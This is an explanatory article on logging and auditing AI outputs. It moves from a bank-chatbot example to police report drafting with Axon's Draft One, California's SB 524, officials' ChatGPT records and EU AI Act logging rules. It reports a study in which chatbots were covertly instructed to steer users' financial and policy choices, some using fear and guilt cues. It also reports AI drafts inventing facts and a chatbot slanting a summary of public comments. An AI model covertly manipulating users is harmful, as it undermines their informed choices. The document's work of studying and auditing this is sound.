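# Logging and auditing the outputs of AI systems

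## What an output log is and what it is meant to show

An output log is a stored record of what an AI system produced, with the time and context of each output. Organisations keep these logs so that someone can later check what a system produced, for whom and under which settings. The practice comes from computer security and is older than today's language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* in its security glossary as a chronological record of system activities, such as accesses and operations.

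For many security purposes, a log only needs to record that an event happened, such as someone opening a file at 14:02. A language model's output is also a piece of writing that people believe, act on and pass on. An answer can steer the reader through the order of its points or by leaving one out, even when every sentence is accurate. Such steering is seldom visible in a single answer. Checking that a log of several thousand answers is complete does not establish whether the log would reveal it.

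### One answer, three records

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on a language model that another company made. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work, and the other company is the provider. A customer whose mortgage deal ends in June asks whether to fix the rate for five years or take a variable rate. The chatbot answers that a five-year fix keeps the payment steady, that a variable rate can go up at any time, and that many homeowners value certainty. It doesn't mention the charge for leaving a fixed deal early or the possibility that the variable rate falls.

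The transcript contains only the text of the conversation, the customer's question and the chatbot's answer. A reader can use it to judge the tone and catch an obvious falsehood, but can't tell from it whether other customers got the same answer or whether the bank had changed the chatbot's instructions the day before.

The log entry holds the same text with metadata, meaning data about an output other than its text. Here the metadata might be the date and time (3 March, 14:02), the customer's account number, the model version and the settings. The settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank gives the model before every conversation. A reviewer can use the metadata to find every answer to the fixed-or-variable question from March, or to compare answers from before and after a model update.

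An audit trail always includes the model version and settings, which a simpler log may lack. It also records the people involved and their later decisions, so that an outsider can reconstruct events. For the mortgage answer, it would include the product sheet that the chatbot retrieved, with the early repayment charge on its second page, and the result of the bank's automatic check for unlicensed advice. It would also include the name of the adviser who read a summary of the chat on 5 March and recommended the fixed deal by telephone, and the customer's signature on 9 March. The recommendation and the signature are AI-mediated decisions, meaning that a person made each one after an AI system had selected, summarised, drafted or recommended something.

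As NIST defines it, an *audit trail* must be enough to reconstruct the events around an operation "from inception to results". A column from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that many teams store the prompt and the answer and believe they have an audit trail. In the column's example, a company's internal assistant answers a question about executive pay correctly, but uses data the employee had no right to see. The transcript doesn't show this problem. To find it, a reviewer needs to know who or what made the request, which data the system retrieved and whether the requester was entitled to them, which safeguards were in force, and which model, configuration and data produced the answer. The column is a practitioner's opinion and gives no figures on how common the mistake is.

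*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls for much the same information from AI systems that act on a company's records: who acted, under what authority, on which data, under which policy and with what outcome. "Outcome" here means whether the software allowed, altered or stopped the action. ISACA's list and Tallam's both end when the answer or action leaves the system, so neither includes the adviser's telephone call or the customer's signature, which anyone studying influence needs.

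Tallam also requires that a reviewer be able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened. If the mortgage trail has no entry for an adviser, it may be that no adviser read the chat, or that one read it on a screen that logs nothing. Tallam therefore has every record carry the identifiers of the records that belong with it, so that a reviewer can see when one is missing. The design is also tamper-evident, meaning that a reviewer can detect later changes or deletions, but it does not prevent them. Tallam tested the reconstruction on a thousand synthetic workflows, and it is still unknown how well it would work on a real bank's untidy systems.

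### Logging, review and audit

Logging is automatic, and the bank's server saves each answer whether or not anyone ever reads it. In a review, a person or a program reads logs to judge the outputs, as when a complaints officer opens the conversation of 3 March. An audit is a structured review against a stated question or standard, with a reported result. The bank's audit team might draw 400 answers about fixed rates, check each against a rule that the answer must mention the early repayment charge, and report the share that failed. NIST's glossary describes an audit as "systematic, independent and documented", but under the same entry an organisation can audit itself, so some audits are more independent than others.

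A good audit trail makes a system more transparent without necessarily explaining it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use, and explainability as making those processes understandable to people. Suppose the bank's system prompt contains the line "help customers see the value of longer deals". The system is transparent in this respect if anyone with the audit trail can read that line. Explaining the output would require knowing whether the line caused the chatbot to praise the fixed deal, since the model might have done so anyway. To find out, the bank would have to put the same question to the same model many times, with and without the line, which it can do only if the log preserved the model version and settings.

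Auditors can evaluate a system without being able to explain its outputs. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against a standard, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. The bank's auditors can establish that a third of the answers left out the charge, even if they don't know why.

### Who can read the record

Contracts and law change the details, but in the mortgage case the usual position of each possible reviewer would be roughly this:

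| Reviewer | Usually sees | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own conversation | Other customers' answers, the system prompt, the model version |
| The deployer (the bank) | Its own logs and settings, and what the customer signed | The provider's training methods, other deployers' logs |
| The provider | Text that passes through its service, model versions, its own test results | What the customer decided afterwards |
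| A hired auditor | The samples and documents that the contract opens | Whatever the client withholds or never logged |
| A regulator | Records that the law entitles it to demand | Everyday traffic that no complaint or inspection has reached |
| A court | Material that the parties must hand over in a dispute | Conversations outside the dispute, logs already gone |
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Published reports, and answers to their own test questions | Private conversations |

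The provider may hold conversations from hundreds of deployers but know nothing about the decisions that followed, while the bank knows the decisions but can compare only its own conversations. Every log also has a retention period, the time an organisation must or may keep it before deletion, which limits what all of them can see. In some fields, the law requires companies to keep logs.

Who reads the log also affects whether people believe the audit's result. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because organisations conduct them differently and rarely publish the results. Standards bodies, audit firms, researchers and civil society groups can conduct external audits. In one of the best-known examples, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported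 bias against defendants of colour.

### Influence, persuasion, framing and manipulation

Influence is the widest of the four terms. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, place coercion, exploitation and persuasion under it. If a customer would have taken the variable rate but takes the fixed one after using the chatbot, the chatbot influenced the customer, even if the only reason was that the page crashed before displaying the variable rate.

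Persuasion is a change in someone's belief or choice caused by a message. For example, a customer leaning towards the variable rate switches to the fixed rate after reading that its payments stay steady. El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. "This offer ends tonight" is manipulation if the bank has set no such deadline and wants to hurry the customer past the small print.

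Framing is the choice of wording, order, emphasis and omission that favours one reading of the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose it when they hear the survival figure.

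Some of what an output log is meant to show is in the text, and some is not. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) makes this distinction for experiments on persuasive messages. Length is an intrinsic feature of a message, so a researcher's word count can be right even if readers don't notice that one message is longer than another. The term "fear appeal" is ambiguous. It can mean a message with certain frightening content, which anyone can find on the page, or a message that made its readers afraid, which researchers can establish only by asking them. O'Keefe advises defining messages by their features and measuring the reader's state separately.

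On that test, framing is a property of the text. Wording and order are visible in a transcript, but only someone who knows what the answer could have contained will notice an omission. The audit trail helps because it includes the product sheet, which lists the repayment charge. Framing is also unavoidable, because the chatbot has to mention one of the two mortgages first, and some philosophers defend deliberate framing on that ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that some jostling is inevitable on a packed train too, but this does not excuse a passenger who pushes a rival out of the door. A reviewer can learn very little from one answer that puts the fixed deal first, but if the log shows that 900 of 1,000 answers to the same question do so and leave out the charge, the chatbot has a slant.

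Showing that an output influenced or persuaded the customer requires knowing what the customer would have believed or chosen otherwise. The signature on 9 March is not enough to establish this, since the customer may have wanted a fixed rate all along. It would take a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened under a different output, usually made with a control group that receives another answer or none.

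An output log contains only some of the evidence needed to identify manipulation. A reviewer can find "ends tonight" in the text, but needs the bank's product calendar to know that it is false and would have to hear from the customer to know whether it worked. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as hidden influence, which fits framing effects but not nagging, because nagging is obvious to its target. Others define it as trickery, which fits deception but not peer pressure. On some accounts, the influencer's intent matters, and a chatbot's system prompt may be the closest thing to evidence of intent. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because real conversations mix them. Reviewers therefore end up searching logs for specific cues from a checklist.

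In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied such a checklist and also measured how the outputs affected readers. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to favour one fund, or read cards slanted the same way, and afterwards divided the money again. The public-policy studies used the same design to measure opinions on a policy. One version of the chatbot was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had only the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive.

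In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found at least one of eight cues in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. Both chatbots changed more opinions than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, and disparaging other people correlated with more, but these correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for multiple tests. In the finance studies, the openly manipulative version strengthened existing preferences more than the milder one, but did not reverse significantly more of them.

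The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two chatbots were equally effective, and the control group read slanted cards rather than nothing. Still, using more than three times as many cues made no detectable difference to the policy results. A reviewer who counts cues in a log learns something about how the chatbot behaves, but the count is a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. The behavior still matters to Akbulut and colleagues, who treat the attempt to manipulate as a harm in its own right.

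### Four questions to ask of any log

The same four questions apply whether the log belongs to a bank, a police department or an AI developer:

- What did the log record? The answer may be text alone, text with metadata, or a trail that runs on to the decision.
- Who read it? A reviewer's position determines which parts of the record were within reach and how far outsiders will trust the result.
- How did the reading cope with volume? El-Sayed and colleagues point to the lack of human review of the vast number of conversations between people and AI systems. A reviewer can take a sample, or use a classifier, a program that sorts logged outputs into categories. A classifier needs checking in its turn: Akbulut and colleagues tested theirs against more than 5,000 human annotations, and then used it only on the policy conversations, the one subject for which they had validated it.
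- What did the reading show, and what did it miss? A slant across many answers can show up in the outputs alone, while a change in the reader's mind calls for a comparison that few logs contain.

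## Records of AI use by police and public officials

Police reports weigh heavily in decisions about whom to charge and whom to hold before trial, as California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 524* (2025), its analysis of a bill on AI-written reports. By 2024, some US police departments were using language models to write the first drafts. The most popular product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. Axon says that 600 departments use Draft One and that it has contributed to 600,000 reports, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. An officer still signs each report, but the signature doesn't show which words the officer wrote.

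### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process as it stood in May 2026:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera's audio uploads to Axon Evidence, the company's online store for police evidence, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also picks a length, from about 200 words to 800.
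3. The software analyses the transcript and suggests details that the officer might add. The officer can type or dictate notes, or skip this step.
4. The model writes a narrative from the transcript and the notes, by default in the first person ("I did this"). Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the model leaves a placeholder in brackets.
5. The officer inserts the draft into an editor, fills in the placeholders and corrects mistakes.
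6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and that it matches their recollection. They then copy the text into the department's own records system, or submit it in Axon's.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and on records from dozens of police agencies. It found that the model used only the dialogue on the recording, not the video. It also found that the model's draft was not kept. If a department used another company's records system, the draft existed only in the officer's browser tab. The officer edited it there and copied the result, and closing the tab erased both the model's text and the history of the edits. Departments that used Axon's records system kept the submitted report but not the model's draft.

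### What the 2025 log contained

Axon promoted its audit log as the main way to check how officers used Draft One. EFF found that the log recorded only when an officer requested a draft, when an officer signed the disclosure statement, and when someone changed the settings. A page from the police department in Bishop, California, for example, shows one officer's request and signature on 6 February 2025. The log contained no text, so a supervisor could learn that an officer had used the model but not what it wrote or what the officer changed. If the officer had generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could check whether they differed.

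Draft One's log kept some of the circumstances but not the answer, whereas the ISACA column warned of companies that keep the prompt and the answer but not the circumstances.

Departments also had trouble identifying which reports involved AI. According to EFF, an administrator could open the log for one officer or one piece of evidence, but could not produce a list of such reports for the whole force. Monroe County, New York, sent EFF hundreds of pages of user logs that did not mention Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, closed EFF's request, saying they could not list their AI-written reports because the reports "are not searchable".

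The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida also uses Draft One, and it found more than 3,000 reports made with the product from December 2024 to March 2025. It requires officers to leave a sentence acknowledging Draft One at the end of each report, so a records manager could search for "draft one". Lafayette had no such rule. Palm Beach could use the footer to identify which reports to read, but not which sentences came from the model. Reading the reports was also expensive, and EFF cut its request to ten after seeing the estimated fees.

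Axon tracked Draft One reports internally, so it could count a police department's AI-written reports when the department could not. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, received a journalist's request in August 2024, an Axon representative first told them to go through individual users' logs. The company then told them about its internal tracking and sent them a spreadsheet.

### Why Axon did not keep the draft

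At a roundtable about the product, Axon's senior manager for generative AI said that the company didn't store the original draft "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. He added that customers would not have to worry about extra copies. According to Axon's user guide, the text is left in the browser tab to keep reports from being stored outside the department's own records system.

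Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that officers don't have to save each version of a report they type. EFF replied that, unlike a typed report, which has one author, a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system with an officer's edits. It argued that the generated draft and the edited report should count as two records.

EFF has the stronger argument. When a report has a single author, discarded drafts are little help in establishing who wrote what, but with Draft One, the main thing a court might want to know is which parts came from the officer and which from the AI. Axon's concern about extra copies is reasonable, since a draft can contain a victim's name and address, but a department can restrict access to a draft without destroying it.

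EFF campaigns against the product and thinks police should not use AI to write reports, so its account of Axon's motives warrants some caution. But an Axon manager described the missing draft in public, which supports EFF's central finding.

EFF believes this gap in the records protects dishonest officers. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and nobody could disprove it. The gap also hurts honest officers, who can't prove that a false sentence came from the model.

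### California's Senate Bill 524

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The bill created California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Unlike the European Union's logging duty for high-risk systems, it deals with one kind of document. Its provisions are short:

- Subdivision (a) requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports that AI wrote "either fully or partially". Such a report must name each AI program, either on every page or within the body of the text, and carry a prominent notice, in wording that the law fixes, that AI wrote all or part of it.
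- The same subdivision requires a signature. The person who prepared the report must verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- Subdivision (b) requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The first draft is the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A draft does not count as the officer's statement.
- Subdivision (c) requires an audit trail for the same period. It must identify at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage behind the report.
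- Subdivision (d) bars the vendor from selling, sharing or otherwise using the agency's information, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. The vendor may still access data to fix faults, reduce bias and improve the system.

The footer and signature resemble what Palm Beach already had. The retained draft is the larger change because it lets a judge or defence lawyer compare the model's text with the officer's.

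The final law is narrower than some earlier versions. Amended wording in the committee's July 2025 analysis would have required the audit trail to also name anyone who changed a report, but the enacted section drops this. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police union group that opposed the bill, told KVPR for its story *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that the original text would have made agencies keep every draft, interim and final version. California therefore preserves only the first and last texts. If an officer edits a draft and a sergeant then edits it again, nobody can tell the officer's changes from the sergeant's by comparing the two surviving texts.

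The section doesn't require anyone to compare the texts either. EFF points out that California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, so outsiders will rarely be able to compare them. The most likely reader is a defence lawyer who has one client's report and can't tell whether the same phrase appears in hundreds of others.

PORAC also told the committee that a notice on every page would make a report seem less reliable, even if the officer had used AI only to correct grammar, and that defence lawyers would exploit this. It expected storage and training costs that the state would not pay.

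### How Axon and police departments responded

While the bill was pending, EFF correctly wrote that Draft One could not comply because it didn't keep the first draft. Axon had to build a new feature, which it scheduled for December 2025. The California Public Defenders Association, a sponsor of the bill, had told the committee that an agency could meet every requirement by adjusting the program's settings.

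The feature stores the model's text as it was before the officer inserted it into the editor. Anyone with permission to generate reports can download the stored drafts, sorted by officer, piece of evidence or police report. New log entries record when the software finished a draft and when someone downloaded or deleted one. Axon also now offers a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, so a department in Lafayette's position no longer has to open each officer's log separately.

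The feature is off by default, which Axon says is to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. It doesn't save the officer's later edits or the notes from step 3, though the log shows whether the officer supplied any notes.

An administrator can also set the system to delete drafts along with the footage they are based on. If the department deletes footage sooner than reports, it will then have a report without its first draft, which California forbids. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than evidence to leave this option off.

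A missing signature can also mislead a reviewer. An officer can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software requires a signature. The log would then show a request for a draft but no signature, much as it would if the officer had discarded the draft.

In October 2025 the Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already produced the audit trail the law required. They were working with Axon on how to store the first draft and on putting the disclosure on every page instead of only the first. The San Diego Police Department's order *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), dated 31 December, authorised no generative AI for police reports. The department issued it because the law requires a policy even from departments that don't use AI.

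Utah requires police reports written with AI to include a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI.

Phoenix police began a 90-day trial of Draft One on 1 October 2026. As ABC15 reported in *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026), every draft in the trial contains a deliberate error that the officer must find before signing. The department's published list of what it will measure includes overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing, but not the accuracy of the reports or how much officers change the drafts.

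### A worked example of draft and final text

EFF asks what a court should make of a report that contains the words "the subject made a threatening gesture". Suppose an officer named Diaz answers a call about two quarrelling neighbours, and the department has kept the first draft. It contains these sentences:

> Mr Cole raised his voice and made a threatening gesture. I told him to step back.

The report that Diaz signed is slightly longer:

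> Mr Cole raised his voice and made a threatening gesture with his right hand. I feared he would hit me and told him to step back.

Comparing the AI draft with the signed report shows that the references to the right hand and the fear were added after the model had finished. If Diaz later testifies that the AI invented the fear, the draft will contradict that testimony. The comparison also shows that the phrase "made a threatening gesture" was in the draft before Diaz began to edit, and that Diaz signed the report with the phrase still in it.

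The model had no video, but it may not have made the gesture up. Someone may have mentioned the gesture on the recording ("Put your hand down!"), which a reviewer can check by listening. The model may have guessed at a gesture because the voices were raised. Or Diaz may have supplied it, in the notes or in a part of the report form that the software also reads. If the log shows that Diaz added notes, nobody can tell the model's guess from Diaz's own account, because Axon doesn't store the notes' contents. A first draft can contain the officer's claims even though the law defines it as "produced solely by artificial intelligence".

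Comparing an AI draft with the signed report also draws attention to the sentences that changed, so it does not help find an error that everyone overlooked. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe a test of Draft One in Australia. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she said that there had been no threats. The officer who reviewed the footage caught the mistake. If the sentence had stayed in the signed report, it would have matched the draft, and only the recording would have exposed the error.

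Absurd mistakes are much easier to catch than plausible ones. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* that a draft in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because a Disney film was playing in the background. Axon's software can deliberately insert similarly obvious errors, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who deletes the squirrels has looked at the page, but might still miss an invented but plausible threatening gesture.

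The amount of editing isn't a reliable sign that an officer checked an AI-generated draft carefully. A department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of a draft's words, but Axon's software counts moved words as changes, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering sentences. The time between the finished draft and the signature may be more useful. An officer who signs after 40 seconds is unlikely to have checked the draft carefully.

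The draft, the report and the log don't show whether the draft affected what Diaz remembers. Diaz may have seen a clear threat and approved the accurate phrase "threatening gesture", or may have skimmed the paragraph. Diaz may also have had only a vague memory of a raised arm, read the phrase, and from then on remembered a threat. The records would be the same in all three cases. Diaz's statement that the report matches their recollection doesn't help, because Diaz signs it after reading the draft.

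Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* summarises a white paper in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that officers should record their memories before an AI's version contaminates them. With such an account, a reviewer could check whether Diaz mentioned the threat before seeing the draft. The notes in step 3 come closest, since Diaz writes them before the draft exists, but they follow the software's suggestions and Axon doesn't keep them. Even an early account would leave some doubt in a single case, because memories also change without AI. To measure the effect of drafts in general, researchers would need a control group of officers who write without AI drafts, as in experiments with writing assistants that favour one side.

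### The technology secretary's ChatGPT records

When officials use ChatGPT through an account, it usually saves their questions and its answers. Public agencies have released some of these conversations under freedom-of-information laws, which entitle the public to request government records.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025 someone asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for an export of his full ChatGPT history. The department's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) lists the outcome as "Information withheld". According to London Freelance Branch's *What's been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*, the department also turned down the first request from Chris Stokel-Walker, a reporter for *New Scientist*, but agreed when he narrowed it to queries that Kyle had entered "in an official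 capacity".

The records of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT use, which *New Scientist* reported on in March 2025, were fairly ordinary. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that he asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and asked for definitions of "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion". He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT answered with a ten-point list of barriers, according to Villegas (2025) in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*.

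The transcript shows that the minister took slow adoption for granted when he asked about small businesses, and an answer that explains the slowness relies on the same assumption. The transcript does not show whether the ten points changed Kyle's mind or entered a policy. To find out, a researcher would need the department's later papers and some idea of what Kyle thought before he asked.

The release was also limited to official queries, so somebody had to separate them from private ones, and outsiders can't check how. *New Scientist* then chose which exchanges to report. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, regretted that the magazine did not publish the raw records with its story. Still, *New Scientist* considers the case a legal precedent for applying freedom-of-information law to chatbot conversations.

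### City officials' conversations in Washington State

A much larger release followed in the United States, where two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focuses on Bellingham and Everett, which responded fastest and most fully. Most of the conversations were about mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails.

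The reporters had no software that marked AI-written passages, so they compared the logs with the documents that the cities had sent or published. Such a comparison was impossible with Draft One in 2025. In a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, about half of the sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. A letter from Everett's mayor urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones came entirely from ChatGPT, after a three-sentence prompt from a member of her administration. Everett had told its staff in 2024 to label AI-generated material meant for outside audiences, but the letter had no label. A speech for the same mayor was only vaguely similar to ChatGPT's version.

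Because the logs contain the prompts, they sometimes show where a slant came from. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) describes a Bellingham resident who complained that the city had not ploughed her street. A staff member pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns but told her that crews had been out. The city sent the result with four words added. The resident found it dismissive before she knew that a chatbot had written it. The reply alone would not have revealed that the staff member had told ChatGPT to defend the city.

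In another conversation, ChatGPT introduced the slant. An Everett employee asked it to find the main themes in public comments on the city's long-term development plan, and it reported "significant concerns" about the pace of growth. The employee had looked through the 29 responses, thought they mostly favoured more housing, and told ChatGPT so. Someone who saw only the summary could not have noticed the problem, and the employee might have missed it too if there had been several thousand comments.

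The cities redacted code for tracking homeless encampments, performance reviews of police staff, other personnel information and details of an open police investigation. The larger gap was that the release included no conversations by elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said that she had used the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so nothing was saved. She considers those chats "transitory" records, which she believes the city need not keep, and says that she now logs in. Without her interview, a reader of the release could have concluded that she had never used a chatbot.

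In several cases a reader can trace ChatGPT's wording to an official act. Everett's council approved changes to the development plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text and analysis. The city also used ChatGPT for parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money. Almost all of the application's 23 letters of support were identical to ChatGPT's drafts. These records establish that officials adopted the wording, but not that the council would have approved a different plan, or that the supporters would have refused to sign, if an employee had written the text. Staff also asked ChatGPT policy questions, such as where to build a light-rail station, and Sanford could not always tell whether they relied on the answers or were only trying it out.

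The conversations most closely tied to a specific decision concern a city contract. Cascade PBS's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* prompted an investigation in the city. An expert on procurement fraud called the exchanges a "major red flag", though he said he could not reach a legal conclusion without all the facts. The employee's motive is unknown, and the released records contained no sign of a financial interest in any of the bidders. If the allegation is correct, the employee had already decided to exclude the vendor and wanted ChatGPT's help with the wording. The log would then be evidence of the employee's intent, but not of ChatGPT's influence on the choice.

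## The European Union's logging duty for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers many more systems than California's law but doesn't require anyone to keep every text those systems produce. Its logging duty applies to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

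### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is a rule about design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change after sale that affects its compliance or its intended purpose
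- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, the collection and review of experience with a system already in use
- helping the deployer monitor the system's operation

The Act has no general list of the "events relevant for" its logging purposes, and an output need not count as one. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, explains that the provider works out what to record from its own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The guide suggests listing the situations that could create a risk, asking developers whether existing logs would catch them, and weighing the costs and benefits of logging anything new. A provider that overlooks a risk when listing these situations will probably not log the events that would reveal it.

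The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator can therefore examine a wrongful match, but the log may contain no image of a wanted person whom the software missed.

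*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of Article 12's recording duty but fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. For example, a thousand entries reading "score produced" would show that the software ran, but wouldn't help a recruiter decide whether to overrule a score.

### Who keeps the logs, and from when

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 19 as requiring providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some uses. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

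The logging duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems already on the market get a further grace period. The amendment also removes machinery from the full high-risk regime, but the Commission must add equivalent logging duties to the separate machinery rules.

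*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards in its recitals. Providers had to prepare for duties such as those in Article 12 without the documents meant to explain how to comply.

### Two unfinished standards

The logging duty depends on two of these standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it for technical detail. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for formal comment (enquiry). CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, plans to publish the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027 and prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027. If both appear on schedule, providers of CV-screening systems would have about six months before their deadline.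 If the Official Journal cites a standard, regulators presume that providers who follow it comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The November 2025 draft in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of unwanted bias, adversarial attacks, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift, a gradual change in how the model performs.
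- **Human oversight:** interventions by the people in charge of the system.

An entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person that generated it, a code for the event type, a measure of the event's severity and data such as an output. Including outputs is optional. According to the summary of the draft in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the required information mostly concerns faults: error codes, the failed operation, attempts to retry it and the steps taken to recover.

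Under the draft, providers select which events to log according to risk, and must explain and justify their criteria in the system's technical documentation. They can also cite limits on storage, processing power or privacy as reasons for leaving events out. If a provider leaves out an event, it should have written down why, and an auditor can challenge that reason. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

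CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, published as a draft in May 2026, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. Under its definition of traceability for Article 12, a provider or authority must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring system could meet that test while describing some applicants more favorably than others, if nobody had identified the difference as a risk.

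Some provisions of the European draft could help an applicant. Its definition of harm covers interference with fundamental rights even when the victim is unaware of it. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take longer than six months. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, also includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. However, the provider still judges which harms are possible and how much traceability the system needs.

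### A CV-screening system's log

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for developers of recruitment software (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Their example system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that software can compare, scores the applicants and produces a ranked shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

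Suppose a software company sells such a system to an employer, and the system also writes a two-sentence summary of each applicant for the recruiter. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A plausible log would contain these events:

| Event | What the entry might contain | Purpose under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The software can't read a CV | Time, file number, error code, whether a person took over | Identifying risks |
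| The system scores an applicant | Applicant number, score, rank, model and prompt versions | Identifying risks; deployer's monitoring |
| A bias monitor raises an alert | Groups compared, size of the gap, threshold | Identifying risks |
| The company changes the model or the prompt | Old and new versions, date, test results | Detecting a substantial modification |
| Scores drift over several months | Distribution of scores in each period | Post-market monitoring |
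| A recruiter overrules the ranking | Old and new rank, reason, user number if privacy law permits | Deployer's monitoring |

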